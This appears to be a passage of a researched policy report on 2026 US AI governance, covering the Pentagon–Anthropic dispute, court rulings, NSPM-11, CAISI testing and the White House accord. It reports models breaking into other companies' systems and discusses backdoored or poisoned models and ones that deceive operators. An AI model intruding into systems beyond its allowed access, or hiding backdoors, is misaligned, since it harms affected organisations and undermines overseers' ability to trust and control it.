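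Hegseth did not estimate the risk of delay or the risk of poor alignment, and which is greater depends heavily on the task. If a chatbot writes a bad summary of a supply report, someone can correct it, and waiting a year for a better chatbot would probably do more harm. But one of the strategy's seven leading projects would build AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution," meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A badly aligned agent doing that work could get people killed before anyone noticed the problem, yet Hegseth applied the same rule to it as to the chatbot.

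His board can't waive statutes, so it could not set aside the model assessments that Congress had ordered three weeks earlier or the duty in Section 1513 to weigh security against delay. However, the chief digital and AI officer, who was in charge of those assessments, now also had to report every month on how fast the department was deploying AI.

The opposing military argument is that commanders won't rely on a system they can't test, so untested AI may be delivered quickly and then go unused. Michael himself came close to making this argument in a March 2 memorandum. He wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned against depending on a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He was explaining why the Pentagon should cut off Anthropic, but a commander would have the same reason to distrust another company's black box.

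### The two limits Anthropic kept

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the company had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over a new deployment. The following facts, which are mostly undisputed, come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

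The Pentagon wanted a contract that made Claude available "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, and it already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But it refused to drop its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only written terms, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or stop it from breaking them.

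Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare was mainly about reliability. Amodei told Michael by email that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the limits were based on knowledge of "how these particular models behave" and were not meant to second-guess the military's expertise. On surveillance, he was concerned that AI makes it possible to watch people in ways legislators never considered, so a use could be legal and still do serious harm.

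The Pentagon's best argument was that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the country fights, because they are accountable for it and a supplier's chief executive is not. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a software company to respond. Anthropic could reply that the military was free to buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

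Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

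Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and accused it of hiding behind "effective altruism." OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to counter sabotage by adversaries. The next day Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

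### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them and that their security reasons appeared to be a pretext.

By then the government had retreated from its most alarming claim, that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to a model once the military was running it. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version.

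That argument is stronger than Lin's ruling suggests. Clark estimates that checking one model for hidden bad behavior takes about a month, and Hegseth's strategy allows no more than that for putting a new model into use. But this is a reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly, and Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why its existing tests were not enough.

In April, however, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's action "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of Anthropic, could justify the supply-risk label (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The third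 judge, Karen Henderson, called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Safety researchers have long warned that nobody can fully predict what AI models will do, and in this case that warning helped the government exclude Anthropic, which had asked it to be careful.

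Both rulings can stand. The appeals court let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. Lin had struck down the wider measures, such as the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to hear the case. The case was still open in November.

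In September, while the lawsuits were still pending, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that 90 percent of the department's classified AI work had already moved from Anthropic to other suppliers (Constantin 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to move the rest by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

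Congress's most concrete response to the underlying problem was the Senate committee's plan to require human control of autonomous weapons by law. The dispute with Anthropic probably added to the unease behind the plan. The plan answers the Pentagon's best argument, because Congress would set the limits and no company would have a veto. But rules on weapons would not resolve the disagreement about surveillance.

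### What the customer wanted

In 2025, Clark compared AI safety to seat belts to argue that customers would choose the safer product. But the Pentagon, one of the most important customers an American AI company can have, chose suppliers that did not insist on these limits.

The seat belt comparison isn't exact, because a seat belt belongs to the driver after the sale, while Anthropic wanted a continuing say in how the Pentagon used Claude. Officials had not complained that Claude was too safe. They had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while its terms included the limits, and the company says its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. The dispute therefore shows that the Pentagon would not accept a supplier's judgment about when a model was reliable enough, not that the military dislikes reliable AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*,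 defended the Pentagon's position, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on its product.

The government also used Anthropic's warnings as evidence against the company. Michael listed its "increasingly hostile" dealings with the press among the reasons it was a security risk, and by August the government's case rested largely on the claim that it could not trust Anthropic. Other developers might decide it is safer to keep doubts about their models private, and commanders would then know less about the systems they use.

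Even so, Anthropic had supporters well beyond the safety movement. Retired senior officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and the Information Technology Industry Council, which later lobbied against chip tracking, backed it in court. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that the law defines supply-chain risk in technical terms and favors reducing risks over outright bans (Hwang and Roland, in *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). These groups mostly wanted to limit the government's power over suppliers, so their support doesn't mean they agreed with Anthropic about weapons.

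Safety helped Anthropic more when it came with a capability officials needed. In April the company withheld its Mythos model from general release and offered it for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed officials before letting outsiders use the model. Amodei met senior White House staff that month, and news reports cited in Lin's ruling indicated that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos. The government had declared Anthropic a security risk just weeks earlier. Officials may have welcomed Anthropic's caution about Mythos because it gave American defenders a head start and left decisions about military operations to the government.

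### What President Trump ordered in June

On June 5 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which turned much of the Pentagon's position into policy for all national-security agencies. It called for faster buying procedures and required them to bring in models from several suppliers. The White House blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors."

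Having several suppliers protects the military if one fails or walks away. It also makes it harder for any of them to insist on limits, because officials can turn to a competitor. President Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says this is widely seen as a response to the Anthropic dispute. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence, so an agency could keep a model like Mythos if it needed one.

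He also ordered agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a military AI system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This benefits safety by stopping a supplier from replacing a model the military has tested with one it hasn't. But a company that discovered a dangerous fault would also need the government's approval before fixing the system or shutting it down.

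The memorandum has more safeguards than Hegseth's strategy:

- Every AI system that agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable."
- Agencies must test systems rigorously, and officials had 120 days to propose standard methods for doing so.
- Agencies may not use AI for censorship or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance."
- Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for how their people use AI.
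- Agencies must give priority to research on making AI reliable and controllable.

President Trump defined steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Five months after Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept imperfect alignment, the president required something very similar to alignment, at least on paper. He justified the requirement on military grounds, saying that troops need full confidence in their tools "when they matter most." This is the reliability version of the safety-as-competitiveness argument, and Trump included it in a presidential order without any company having to make it a condition of sale.

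The ban on surveillance is weaker than the limit Anthropic wanted. It covers only surveillance that is already unauthorized or illegal, while Amodei was worried about surveillance that the law still permits. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the administration was paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

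The clearest loss was President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, which NSPM-11 canceled along with its guidance. The guidance had forbidden uses such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required agencies to assess the risks of high-impact systems. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called the change a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. President Trump gave officials 90 days to write a replacement policy and a classified annex, so some of the old rules may have returned in a form the public can't see.

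He also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and told him to review it every year. The order required the new version to respect the chain of command, but did not specify how much human control a weapon needs. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned contractors that the update could radically change how the United States fights with AI. Hegseth would also have to deal with disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon, a problem Tan (2026) pointed out in July in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The update was due in early September, but as of December 5 there was no public sign of it.

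## Government testing of frontier models: why it stayed voluntary

The federal government has tested frontier models before release since 2024, but only when their developers agree. In the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced a model with alarming hacking skills, some White House officials wanted to make this testing compulsory. They ended up with a voluntary system, and President Trump delayed even that because he thought it might endanger the American lead over China.

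### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in late 2023. The institute had no power over companies, so it depended on their cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it examine their models before and after release.

That October, President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, made the institute the government's main contact for such testing. The institute was to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could act maliciously on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models. The last two tests come close to testing for loss of control.

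In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records. He complained that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. The department told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks and gave hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons as examples, but no longer listed autonomous behavior. The center also got the more competitive job of comparing American models with those of rival countries and looking for backdoors in the foreign ones.

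The testing itself changed less than the announcement suggested. CAISI kept and expanded a testing taskforce that brings in experts from the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center has continued testing frontier models as it did under President Biden. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

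On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The companies would submit new models for review before public release, and government scientists would check them for cyberattack risks, military misuse and other national-security flaws, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Later that month, the Commerce Department took down the page about the agreements without explanation. There is no public sign that it ended them.

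### An office that companies and officials can ignore

CAISI has about $15 million to spend this year, part of it borrowed from a government technology fund. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their newest models that summer listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported findings privately, but outsiders could not know.

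The center also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee, wrote to Lutnick in August to ask why, and called the vacancy dangerous at a time when Chinese models were improving quickly.

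In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out a new presidential order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to the White House (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He wrote that CAISI's reports supported the "fight to maintain American leadership in AI." They had shown American businesses the security flaws in DeepSeek's models, he said, and publishing them also helped American researchers.

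Budd was using competition with China to defend a testing office against a president of his own party. His examples were all tests of Chinese models, which were the easier part of the office's work to defend. Some of that testing survived the pause. In July, CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But Khanna complained that the center no longer published anything about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a task the administration itself had assigned in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

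A statute would make the office harder to sideline. In 2024, committees in both chambers approved bills to authorize the AI Safety Institute, but neither became law. The House Science Committee tried again in the last week of June 2026 with the AI Security and Innovation Act. The bill would write CAISI's current duties into law, authorize $20 million for it and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some members wanted closer to the $100 million in the Great American AI Act, but a procedural rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

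Committee members readily accepted that CAISI was useful. In an opening statement published by the House Science Committee Republicans, the chairman connected it with protecting critical infrastructure and keeping American leadership in AI, and said its funding should perhaps be higher than the amendments proposed. The bill would not let CAISI demand a model from anyone, which probably helps explain the bill's appeal. There is no public sign that the full House has voted on it.

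### The order President Trump would not sign

The White House took up testing that April because Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then Federal Reserve chairman, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos.

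Officials first considered stricter oversight. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) recalls talk of an "FDA for AI," and *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026) reported that the idea of a mandatory review came up in early May and was soon dropped. By May 8, the planned order did not require approval for new models, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026).

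On May 21, President Trump called off a signing ceremony with AI executives hours before it was due to begin. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to do anything that would get in the way.

David Sacks had spoken to him the night before. According to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which draws on Politico's reporting, Sacks made three points:

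- The companies were already cooperating with the government.
- A federal review could slow innovation and give China an edge.
- A voluntary review might later become mandatory.

Politico also heard a more mundane explanation, that the top chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies. Both explanations could be true, but the president publicly gave the China argument, which matches what Sacks had told him.

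This was an odd argument to use against an order that didn't require any company to take part. A developer that thought the review would make it lose the race could have declined. The objection makes sense only with Sacks's last point added, that a company might feel unable to refuse the government, or a later president might make the review mandatory. That fear isn't silly, but it is about a possible future rule, and it was enough to stop a voluntary measure.

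On the other side, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged the president to sign and asked for more oversight of "potentially dangerous" models.

### Ninety days became thirty

President Trump signed the order on June 2, without a ceremony. The final text, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), differed little from the leaked draft. Developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the draft. The final text also gave the commerce secretary a formal place in the consultations, above the director of NIST.

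The best-known sentence in the order bars reading the order as authorization for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) presented this as a feature of the new version, but the same words were in the draft that the president rejected, so they were added before the ceremony was canceled. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had pushed for the wording.

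The industry got a 12-day delay and a shorter window because the president was worried about China. Some companies had wanted 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works for the lobbying firm BGR, said Sacks may have won the battle over timing but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway" (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)).

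The shorter window also matters less than it seems. Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners," such as banks or software companies that need to fix their systems first, though many news reports described the window as a month before public release. If a company planned to give a model to those partners on September 1 and to the public on November 1, the government could have it from August 2, three months before the public. And because the limit is "up to" 30 days, a company could offer three days and still be taking part.

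### A secret test of hacking ability

The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark, or scored set of tasks, for "advanced cyber capabilities." Testers might, for example, give a model a program with a hidden flaw and see whether it can find the flaw, write code that exploits it and use that code to get into a protected network. The director of the NSA decides what score qualifies a model as a "covered frontier model." Developers can ask whether a model still in training would qualify, and if it does, they can share it early and help officials choose the trusted partners.

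There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret. If they were published, developers could train their models on them, which would make the scores meaningless, and hostile governments would learn which abilities worried US officials most. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it evenly. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who otherwise welcomed the order, told the Associated Press that so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent" and that officials could use it against a company they were fighting with, like Anthropic. He had reason to worry, since the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk three months earlier.

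The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking would not be a covered model, even if it could guide an amateur through making a pathogen or tended to deceive its operators. CAISI can still look into those risks under its own agreements, but the most senior officials and the NSA's experts would concentrate on one of the several dangers that the 2024 memorandum listed.

Officials met the August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start to use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that it was still secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November the administration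 declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them and reached an agreement with the government in September.

This much secrecy undercuts the claim that testing helps American companies compete. Customers might prefer an American model because the US government has tested it, but only if they know that the test took place and roughly how it went. A secret test can still help the NSA prepare its defenses and let a developer fix a problem quietly, but it can do little for buyers' trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the June order, makes the related complaint that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith."

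### The September accord

On September 29 the president and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The text fits on one page, with the signatures on another. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as follows:

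1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
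4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

Banks use a similar arrangement, and it has an advantage over a single test before release because people keep checking after the model is in use. But everyone involved works for the company or has been hired by it. Nobody in government receives the reports, and the accord doesn't tell the outside auditor what to do if the board ignores a warning. The binding audits in the FRONTIER Act would at least require a company to answer its verifier in writing.

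The government's three arrangements of 2026 differ in what they cover and who does the checking:

| | CAISI agreements, May | Executive order, June | White House accord, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | CAISI's scientists | The NSA and other agencies | Company staff and an outside auditor |
| Risks | Cyberattacks, military misuse, national-security flaws | Hacking ability | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, alignment, unintended hacking |
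| When | Before public release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | During training and use |
| Can a company refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the three, only the accord calls for monitoring alignment, and it leaves that job to the companies. The government kept responsibility for hacking risks, which it understands best, since the NSA has decades of experience with hacking and very little with AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

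President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It creates no legal duty, though the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start," and two months later he was asking Congress for much more. But Sacks made it sound as though the job was done, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

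Huang, whose company had spent the year fighting limits on its chip sales, put the argument that safety helps companies compete most neatly. "Trust and innovation are not in conflict," he said. "Safety is how trust is earned." Clark had told the Select Committee nearly the same thing with his comparison to seat belts. By the fall of 2026, the idea was respectable enough for Nvidia's chief executive to say it beside the president, though agreeing with it at that event created no legally enforceable obligations.

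The accord is easy to confuse with an executive order that President Trump signed the same day. That order, summarized in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and has nothing to do with testing. It does explain the accord's title, since the administration's new term covers even ordinary chatbots.

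### Did hacking bring testing back?

The administration changed course mostly because of officials' alarm about Mythos, though CAISI was examining models before Mythos became known and the 2025 Action Plan had asked for such evaluations. In April 2026, more senior officials became concerned. The Treasury secretary helped lead the work on the June order, a role that fits a measure about bank security better than one about beating China. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* also attributes the change of course to alarm about Mythos.

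Competition with China did appear in the order's stated purpose, which promises to strengthen "our global AI dominance." The drafters had used the same phrase in May to present a safety measure as a way to compete, but the president still stopped that draft because he thought the review would undermine American dominance.

Hacking incidents kept the subject alive over the summer, but they did not set the timing of the government's tests. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported on August 3 that officials had finalized the tests days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The president had set that deadline in June, so the tests were due at that time anyway. The accord looks more like a response to the incidents, because its passage about models that enter systems in unintended ways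 describes what three of the signatories had recently admitted. Anthropic alone had reported four such cases by then.

None of this made testing compulsory, partly for a legal reason. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) explains that a mandatory review would probably need an act of Congress, except for companies that sell to the government, and Congress was not close to passing one. Sacks's first point also had some merit, because the leading developers were cooperating. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary only in form, since it created a lasting system for testing that a later administration could use more forcefully. Sacks feared that outcome, though Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, might have hoped for it. Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly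 discovered" the need for something it had dismantled.

But the administration could stop a model without a new law, and it did. By July the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took at least one of them offline. The administration had also held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days earlier and that its findings had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle among Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. Bessent and the chief of staff then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

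President Trump turned down a voluntary review in May because it might slow American companies. Within two months, his officials were blocking American models through a process that companies could not plan for. A developer that cared about speed might reasonably have preferred a compulsory 30-day test with published rules.
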